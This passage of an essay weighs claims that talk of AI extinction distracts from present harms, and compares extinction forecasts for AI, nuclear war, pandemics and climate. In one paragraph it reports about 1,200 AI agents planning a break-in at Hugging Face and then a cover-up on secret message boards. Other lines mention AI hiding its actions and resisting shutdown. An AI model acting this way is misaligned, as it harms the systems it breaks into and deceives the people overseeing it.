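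Talk of extinction could leave these people worse off in several ways. The public may worry about killer machines and overlook police software. Lawmakers, who pass few technology bills in any year, may spend their time on superintelligence. Foundations and universities may move grants and jobs from research on present harms to research on extinction. And companies may gain money and influence if people believe their technology is almost godlike, then use both to resist rules on the products they already sell.

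In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggerated claims about AI cause harm more directly, by encouraging armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready and by making people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. This is plausible, but ordinary advertising exaggerates too, and a hospital manager who hears that AI might kill everyone could just as well become more cautious.

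### Four supposed effects

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as two premises:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from harms that AI does today.

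For each effect they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. Their answers were mostly unfavourable to the argument:

| Supposed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can support both kinds of work |
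| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners are prominent too | Probably not. Their wealth and existing power explain it better | It could, if they push for self-regulation |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Little evidence | Doubtful. OpenAI whistleblowers said it had restricted what staff could tell regulators about safety | Yes, if companies also played down present harms |
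| Politicians write laws about future AI | Recent laws suggest not | Doubtful. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

The comparison behind their answer about executives is a good one, because an industry evidently doesn't need frightening stories about itself to influence politicians. Tobacco and energy companies dominated policy debates for decades by playing down the dangers of their products.

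Their evidence that companies attend to present harms is thinner. They cite Google, which took its Gemini model's image feature offline in February 2024. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the model's pictures "unacceptable" because they were biased and historically inaccurate. But those pictures had embarrassed Google worldwide. A man arrested by mistake or a badly paid worker in Nairobi embarrasses a technology company much less, and the critics think everyone is forgetting people like these.

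Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They concede some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about discrimination might put effort into removing biased and abusive text from the training data, while one worried about superintelligence might think this would achieve nothing.

They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald as evidence that present harms have not lost attention or funding overall. It found that Google searches about AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations working on it had kept their funding. This doesn't quite answer the critics, because the trend alone can't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. If interest in AI ethics grew by a tenth during that time, for example, it might otherwise have grown by a half.

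### An experiment on public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, avoided this difficulty by choosing at random who would read about extinction. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

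Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's current harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took the headlines from real news stories but had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

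Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction argument is right about the public, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's answers. A P value is the chance of a change at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they also calculated stricter P values that adjust for the number of tests.

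| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
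| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it. In Study 3, all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

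One result favours the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, though the adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold for significance. Study 3 was larger and found a small rise instead. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Unlike Study 3, Study 2 included British participants and asked each person about one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them, and either difference might help explain the gap.

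Participants also thought that existential risks would have about the same impact as immediate ones. That would be a strange belief about human extinction, so many of them may not have taken the scenario literally.

Five headlines are far less exposure than the months of coverage that began in September 2026, and participants gave their ratings in the same session. More importantly, people can rate two dangers highly at once, but the distraction argument is mostly about things that have to be divided, such as a committee's hearings or a foundation's budget. Public opinion affects those indirectly at best. So the experiments are good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or false information, but they aren't evidence about its effect on laws and funding.

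### Laws

Talk of extinction does not appear to have crowded out measures against AI's present harms in 2023 and 2024. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024. The same year he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because, he said, smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

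Laws elsewhere show the same mixture. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans companies from scraping photographs off the internet to build face-recognition databases, and requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess the risk of losing control of them. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent.

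Opponents of regulation have caused most of the setbacks to laws on present harms. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which removed both its provisions on discrimination and its safety tests for powerful models. In December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws that singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. A month earlier the European Commission had proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, mainly to make compliance easier for businesses. Neither Trump nor the Commission argued that the time should go to extinction risk instead.

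The critics have one good example of a government setting aside a present harm to concentrate on larger dangers. Rishi Sunak's government set up Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park that gave much attention to loss of control. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on the most serious risks. But those risks included cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse as well as weapons, so the change owed at least as much to ordinary worries about crime and national security as to fear of extinction.

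Events since September 2026 could provide a better test. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States has strict safety rules. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Coxon's warning then set off a new round of demands in Washington. If Congress holds fewer hearings on surveillance or AI weapons in 2027 than it did in 2025, the critics will have a stronger case. But it might hold more, because lawmakers who have started to worry about AI companies may look at everything else the companies do.

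### Research money

Marcus thinks people who warn of extinction have been "fabulous" at raising money, and estimates in his reply to Anderson Cooper that they have received perhaps a billion dollars in total. He complains that none of the safety work it paid for has led to a demonstrated solution to the central problem. That is a fair criticism, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence lends it some support. But even if the money was wasted, that doesn't show it was taken from work on other harms.

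Whether the billion drew money away from other harms depends on where it would have gone otherwise. Many of the large donors, such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, came to AI because they feared extinction. If they had never heard of the danger, they might have funded work on the risks of pandemics or nuclear weapons, but probably not research on the harms of face recognition. Meanwhile, in October 2025, ten American foundations with other interests, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a programme on AI's effects on democracy, work, education, culture and security. That doesn't prove that present harms get enough money, and both sums are tiny compared with what the companies spend on making AI more capable.

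Work on extinction and work on other harms are more likely to compete for people than for money, because a foundation can raise more money but a doctoral student can write only one thesis. A week after the *Nature* editorial, the *Washington Post* published an article about how Stanford and other elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". According to *Big bang, low bar*, the critics it quoted said that believers obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". If a talented student studies deceptive superintelligences instead of discrimination, research on discrimination loses a researcher, even if the other subject is important. It is hard to know how often this happens, because some students who study superintelligence would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable or left the subject altogether.

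### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such critics accept a company's claims about its product's power and dispute only whether that power is good, so they end up advertising the product. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the idea to extinction in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

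Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, gives the fullest recent version of this argument in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In his account, warnings of extinction promote AI by implying that a machine that could destroy humanity must be extraordinarily powerful, so society should invest an enormous share of its resources in it. The danger also becomes a reason for responsible people to build the machine before irresponsible ones do. Seymour's account explains why someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% would still work on AI, which puzzles many outsiders.

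Critics often charge all at once that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, that the companies profit from the warnings, and that the warnings are false. Each of these charges could be true without the others. In August 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, and that Germany might be working on one. Their letter helped to start the American programme that built the bomb, so it helped bring about what it warned of, which is close to what Seymour describes. But both men were sincere, and they were right that uranium could be used to make such a bomb.

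The critics have largely conceded that the warnings of extinction are sincere. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Coxon had insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt". Marcus accepts that some people at these companies believe it. Seymour accepts that at least these two men do, although Phillips quotes an earlier post in which Seymour called such claims "a PR game". Seymour's two remarks are compatible if the staff mean what they say and their employers find it useful.

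Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. He has a point about selection, since someone who expects AI to be the most important invention in history is more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic than someone who expects a modest improvement in software. Widespread belief inside a company, even if sincere, is therefore weaker evidence than the same belief among people who joined for other reasons. But selection would also favour optimists, since few people who expected disaster would want to help cause it, and it can't explain why Hinton became more worried after a lifetime in the field.

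It is harder to establish whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction. Marcus believes the net effect of ten years of such warnings has been to make the leading companies "wealthier and more powerful". Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction brings in investment, but they looked mainly at the boom that followed ChatGPT. The earlier history supports Marcus's view. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google's DeepMind might do with advanced AI, and a group of OpenAI's staff later founded Anthropic because they wanted more attention to safety. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with helping DeepMind to raise money when hardly anyone took it seriously. Yudkowsky wanted to discourage the race to build AGI, but without his warnings there might be fewer companies in it.

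A new warning of extinction doesn't necessarily bring in billions today. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, became the world's most valuable company under Jensen Huang, a chief executive who has repeatedly dismissed talk of doom. Investors can also see revenue now, which they could not in 2015.

The two companies' plans to sell shares in September 2026 give mixed evidence. Randall (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Altman decided a listing would be "ill-advised" for the time being. Barmann (2026) connects the decision with the public alarm in *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*. If he is right, the warnings did OpenAI some harm. Gebru told Duran that the companies had been "amping up this rhetoric" because of their coming share sales and the defence contracts they wanted, and were now using it as an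 excuse not to sell shares. But it is hard to see what would count as evidence against a marketing plan if both selling and not selling count as signs of one.

Anthropic went ahead with plans to sell shares to the public despite the alarm over safety. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, reported that the company was still likely to list that year, and in late October it filed the prospectus. Strong demand for the shares would not prove that fear helps sell them, because investors would also be buying into a business with very fast revenue growth.

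Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because a company that misleads investors in one can end up in court. In it, Anthropic warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risks out of 335 (28%), compared with 38 out of more than 250 (at most 15%) in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX. The risks Anthropic lists include models that develop too fast for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, and systems that "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

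Lawyers list such risks in a prospectus mainly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't told, so the length of the list doesn't prove that Anthropic's executives are worried. But the warning appears in the part of the document meant to protect the company from lawsuits, which is an unlikely place for a sales pitch. The founders' letter to investors fits Seymour's description much better, because its warning is hard to separate from its boast. The founders write that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay adds that Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the dangers.

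### Whether the warnings are true

Whether people who warn of extinction are sincere or stand to profit doesn't settle whether they are right. Seymour also makes a separate argument, that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He says researchers can describe it as having a goal because this helps them predict what it will do, but the "goal" is only a regularity in its output. He thinks people who fear superintelligence go from this harmless way of talking to believing that the goal is a real cause, which could produce further goals such as survival.

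He is right that people slip into this too easily, and that a regularity in a laboratory test may not hold elsewhere. But a system without an inner life can still do damage, just as a thermostat with the wrong setting will overheat a house. Safety depends on whether an AI keeps adjusting its behaviour to reach the same result when circumstances change. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have done some of this. Futrelle describes about 1,200 of them planning the break-in and then a cover-up on secret message boards they had set up. He points out that they weren't superhumanly clever and could not feel the excitement they expressed, but they were well coordinated and very persistent. This is a long way from extinction, but it counts against the claim that the companies invented the whole idea to impress investors.

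Phillips has a simpler reply to people who have heard too many false alarms. Overpopulation, the millennium bug and the Large Hadron Collider did not end the world, and some of the people now warning about AI come from the same industry that promised so much for cryptocurrency. But he argues that earlier false alarms don't prove this one false, just as the story of the boy who cried wolf does not teach that there is "no such thing as wolves".

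### Regulatory capture

An industry can capture its regulator without bribing anyone, because officials who don't understand a technology have to ask somebody about it, and the people who know most usually work for the companies that make it.

Critics on the left and the right both accuse AI companies of using fear of extinction to get the rules they want, but disagree about which rules those are. Gebru thinks the companies want weak rules. Goodman quotes her objection that their leaders advertise their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". A regulator preparing for superintelligence may not ask why a hospital's transcription program invents symptoms. Investors and officials who oppose regulation, such as Palihapitiya and Sacks, suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules because its smaller competitors could not afford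 to comply.

Strict rules could have that effect. If every developer had to spend $20 million a year on safety tests, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its revenue of about $65 billion, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half and might give up. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 was meant to avoid this by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have fallen almost entirely on the largest companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after asking for changes, said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the industry as a whole were using talk of extinction to get strict rules, its biggest companies should have welcomed that bill.

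The voluntary standards that executives signed at the White House in September 2026 fit Gebru's theory better, since they are not legally binding. But if the companies were spreading fear to keep regulation weak, they took a large risk. Swoboda and colleagues think that frightening people about AI is more likely to tighten regulation of present systems than to loosen it. The Sanders bill, which would outlaw what OpenAI and Anthropic hope to build, suggests that the risk was real.

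Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) describes a subtler kind of capture, in which talk of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition to AI companies and efforts to regulate them. Companies could avoid regulation of today's models without weakening any rule, as long as lawmakers wrote rules only for future ones. An employer whose software wrongly rejects older applicants, for example, would be unaffected by a law about training runs above 10^25 operations. This is the most plausible version of the charge, and it doesn't depend on anyone lying. But actual laws have mostly dealt with present harms as well, which weakens it.

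Lawmakers can also guard against this distraction by choosing measures that address both present harms and the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's present problems could help to prevent extinction. For example, developers could be required to let independent testers examine their systems before release, and to report serious failures afterwards. The testers could look for racial bias in one model and attempts to escape supervision in another. With such testing, Detroit's police might have known, before they drove to Williams's house, how often their program confused one Black man with another.

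## How AI compares with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

A foundation or government dividing money between AI and older dangers needs some idea of how big each danger is. Several groups have published estimates, and those that compared the dangers ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. They disagree about which danger is most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, and about the size of nearly every danger they compared.

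### The estimates side by side

The best-known list of these dangers is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. For each danger, he gave his personal estimate of the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent about five months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the institute summarised the results on AI. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left.

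*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports answers that a standing panel of AI experts gave in May and June 2026. The panel considered two scenarios, one with slow AI progress until 2030 and one with rapid progress.

All the figures below are medians except Ord's, and a dash marks a missing figure.

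| Who and when | Outcome and period | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 (historical) | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% engineered, 0.01% natural | 0.1% | 17% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (historical) | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 1.8% | – | 9.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (historical) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% | – | 1% |
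| Experts, 2022 (historical) | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | – | – | – | 20% |
| Experts, 2022 (historical) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – | – | – | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (historical) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | – | – | – | – |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – | – |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | – | – | – | 15% |

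In the experts' rows for 2022, the AI figures come only from AI specialists, while the figures for any cause come from experts in every field.

Some recent headlines use "catastrophe" for much smaller events than the tournament did. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study by MIT researchers, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by 2030. The study's threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the tournament's was at least 800 million deaths.

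Individuals disagree far more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of a 70% risk of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

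### Catastrophe and extinction give different rankings

In 2022 the superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing the median extinction forecast for each risk by the median catastrophe forecast suggests, roughly, that they thought 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones and less than 1% of biological ones. A nuclear war ends when the missiles run out, and a virus is unlikely to reach everybody, but a hostile superintelligence could continue to hunt down survivors.

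The same superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5% from nuclear war and 0.01% from AI, and the risk of extinction at 0.001% from nuclear war and 0.0001% from AI. They ranked AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction only in their forecasts for 2050 and later.

On the superforecasters' figures, AI and nuclear war are close to equally dangerous to people alive today. AI causes about 44 million expected deaths by 2100 (each possible death toll multiplied by its probability, then added together) and nuclear war about 37 million. These totals assume that extinction kills 8 billion people and that every lesser catastrophe kills exactly 800 million. If a nuclear war starved a third of the world, nuclear war would be the greater danger. AI is clearly the greater danger only if one gives extra weight to the loss of all future generations.

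Even a catastrophe as the tournament defines it may never have happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades rather than within five years. The five-year limit is especially ill-suited to climate change. If rising temperatures killed 10 million people a year for eighty years, 800 million would die, yet no five-year period would come near the threshold. The lack of climate figures in the table therefore doesn't mean that climate change is harmless.

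By 2026 AI had also moved up the ranking of catastrophic risks, at least among people who study it. The median AI expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, which already looks out of date in mathematics. But the rapid scenario requires machines that match or surpass the best people at physical as well as mental tasks, so actual progress may well fall between the two.

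### How the forecasters have done since

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and those on AI were poor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress, while the experts had given 24.6%. One measure was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

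The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, so their record doesn't show that the experts' 3% for extinction is the better number. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. They were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. The institute found no correlation between a forecaster's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

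Because nobody could check some forecasts for decades, the tournament also rewarded people for how well they predicted other participants' answers. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. Their skill may reflect good judgement or familiarity with the group.

The superforecasters' own answers about AGI suggest a better correction. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, their median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. They used AGI to mean AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, which does not exist yet. If it arrives around 2030, it will have decades longer to do damage before 2100 than if it arrives in 2065, so a superforecaster who now expects it that soon should probably put the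 risk by 2100 between 1% and 3%. That is several times the figure in the table, but still far below Hinton's or Irving's.

Ord's expectations also need updating, and he has done some of this himself. In his book he called a war between great powers "almost unthinkable" in the 2020s. By 2024, he explained in *The Precipice Revisited*, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to war, the last big arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in 2026, and stockpiles that had shrunk since 1986 would probably grow. He thought nuclear risk had risen, climate risk had fallen and the picture for pandemics was mixed.

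Ord was somewhat reassured that language models aren't inherently agents and that they might level off near human ability because they learn from human writing. He acknowledged that people might turn the models into agents or find new ways to train them, and companies have since done both.

### What the numbers rest on

Historians can count the times nuclear war came close. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba, and in 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly treated a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. Physicists can model how much smoke burning cities would produce and how much it would dim the sun. This evidence is far from perfect, because nobody knows how close each near miss came to war, but it gives forecasters more than intuition to work with. Ord rated the existential risk no higher because scientists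 know of no way that a full-scale war with today's arsenals would lead to extinction.

Ord divides the problem of climate change into how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause and how much damage the warming will do. Scientists have made progress on the first two. Emissions are now well below the worst pathway in older studies. The UN's climate panel had put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the range is now 2.5°C to 4°C. This makes extreme warming, which accounted for most of the existential risk, less likely.

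Pandemics fall somewhere in between. History shows how often natural ones occur, and Covid killed more than 25 million people by Ord's count, or about 0.3% of humanity. An engineered virus could be much worse, but nobody has yet released one designed to kill as many people as possible. Without such a precedent, forecasts differ widely. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 330 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from the same cause, while for AI the gap is about 26 times. Ord's broader definition of disaster explains some of the difference, but surely not all of it.

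Human extinction from AI has no past cases, no near misses that most experts accept and no physical model, so forecasters have to rely on arguments about goals and power, tests of weaker systems and guesses about the future. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who publish probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

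The survey of AI researchers produced inconsistent estimates. The median was 5% among those asked how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10% among those asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the first question should also have lowered the answer, but the median stayed at 5%. The means were between 14% and 20%, because a minority gave very high figures.

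Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending a discussion at Harvard, who gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. People who attend an event on extinction, or who choose to work on it, are unlikely to be a typical sample. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI.

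All this is as good a reason to distrust the low figures as it is to ignore the high ones, though sceptics often use it only for the latter. Nobody derived 0.38% from data either, and the fact that AI has not yet caused human extinction is no evidence about systems that don't exist. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, admits in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

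A very low estimate of the danger requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it. Suppose a sceptic puts the danger at 0.01% because of an argument she is 99% sure is sound, but would put it at 10% if the argument were wrong. Her overall estimate should be (0.99 × 0.01%) + (0.01 × 10%), or about 0.11%, which is eleven times as high as it would be if she had no doubt about the argument.

Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates, though by a smaller factor. Someone who is 80% sure of an argument that extinction is 95% likely, and who would otherwise put the chance at 1%, should put it at about 76%. Even 80% confidence is generous, because an argument for near-certain extinction has many steps, any of which could be wrong.

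### Four barriers to disaster

One way to get beyond gut feeling is to divide the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the two premises that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then list four ways in which people might survive:

- Technical plateau: science never produces AI that powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans it.
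- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AI does have goals that would lead to disaster, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

Humanity needs only one of these barriers to hold. A disaster happens if all four fail, so its probability is

(1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*),

where each letter is the chance that a barrier holds, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%.

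The table shows how different people's inputs change the result. The first three rows are Cappelen and colleagues' own, and the others are illustrations.

| View | Plateau holds | Ban holds | Alignment holds | Oversight holds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
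| Sceptic who thinks AI is overhyped | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Sceptic who thinks engineers can control AI | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.81% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each barrier as the pessimist, and gets a risk 6,561 times smaller. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) could come from differences like these, none of which looks as extreme by itself. The table also shows that it is hard to bring the risk close to zero with one argument. A sceptic who is 90% sure of a technical plateau, but has no strong view on alignment or oversight, still gets a risk above 2%.

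Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the danger is significant, at least about 5%, and that strong optimism is unreasonable. They consider the next few thousand years and count the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their figures are not directly comparable with forecasts for 2100. In a later project by Karger's institute, about 11 sceptics and a similar number of worried people debated AI for dozens of hours. Neither group moved much towards the other. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. But they disagreed mostly about timing. Both groups thought AI could well lead to a very bad outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance of this at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

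The calculation depends on each barrier's chance of success given that the others have failed, which people easily get wrong. If companies race so hard that a ban fails, they will probably also spend too little on oversight, making it less likely to work when humanity needs it. Anyone who uses each barrier's ordinary chance of success will therefore underestimate the risk. But the choice of four barriers is arbitrary, and a fifth with a 50% chance of holding would halve every result in the table.

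In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that Cappelen and colleagues never show why alignment is likely to fail. They expect AI systems' goals to conflict with people's, and Svarc replies that conflict need not lead to destruction. Countries have long-term goals, favour some people over others and regularly come into conflict, but that alone doesn't show they will wipe out humanity. He would want to see a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

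Svarc makes a similar argument about power. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Instrumental convergence would threaten humanity only if, for a wide range of goals, seeking power remained an AI's best option even when doing so destroyed people. Svarc thinks nobody in this exchange has defended that much stronger claim.

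If Svarc is right, a moderate optimist could reasonably raise the chance that alignment holds from 50% to 90%, which cuts the risk from 6.25% to 1.25%. But he mainly shows that the case against alignment is incomplete. He offers little evidence that alignment will succeed, and says that all claims about the motives of future AI are speculative. His objection therefore allows an estimate of 90%, but gives people who chose 50% little reason to raise theirs.

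### When a small probability is enough

People can act on the risk before settling whether it is 0.4% or 10%. Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who wrote *Big bang, low bar*, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that made its rubber seals had warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the agency's engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

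Price suggests holding AI to the standard of commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He regards that as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that limit, and even 0.01%, the top of LeCun's range, is 1,000 times the limit.

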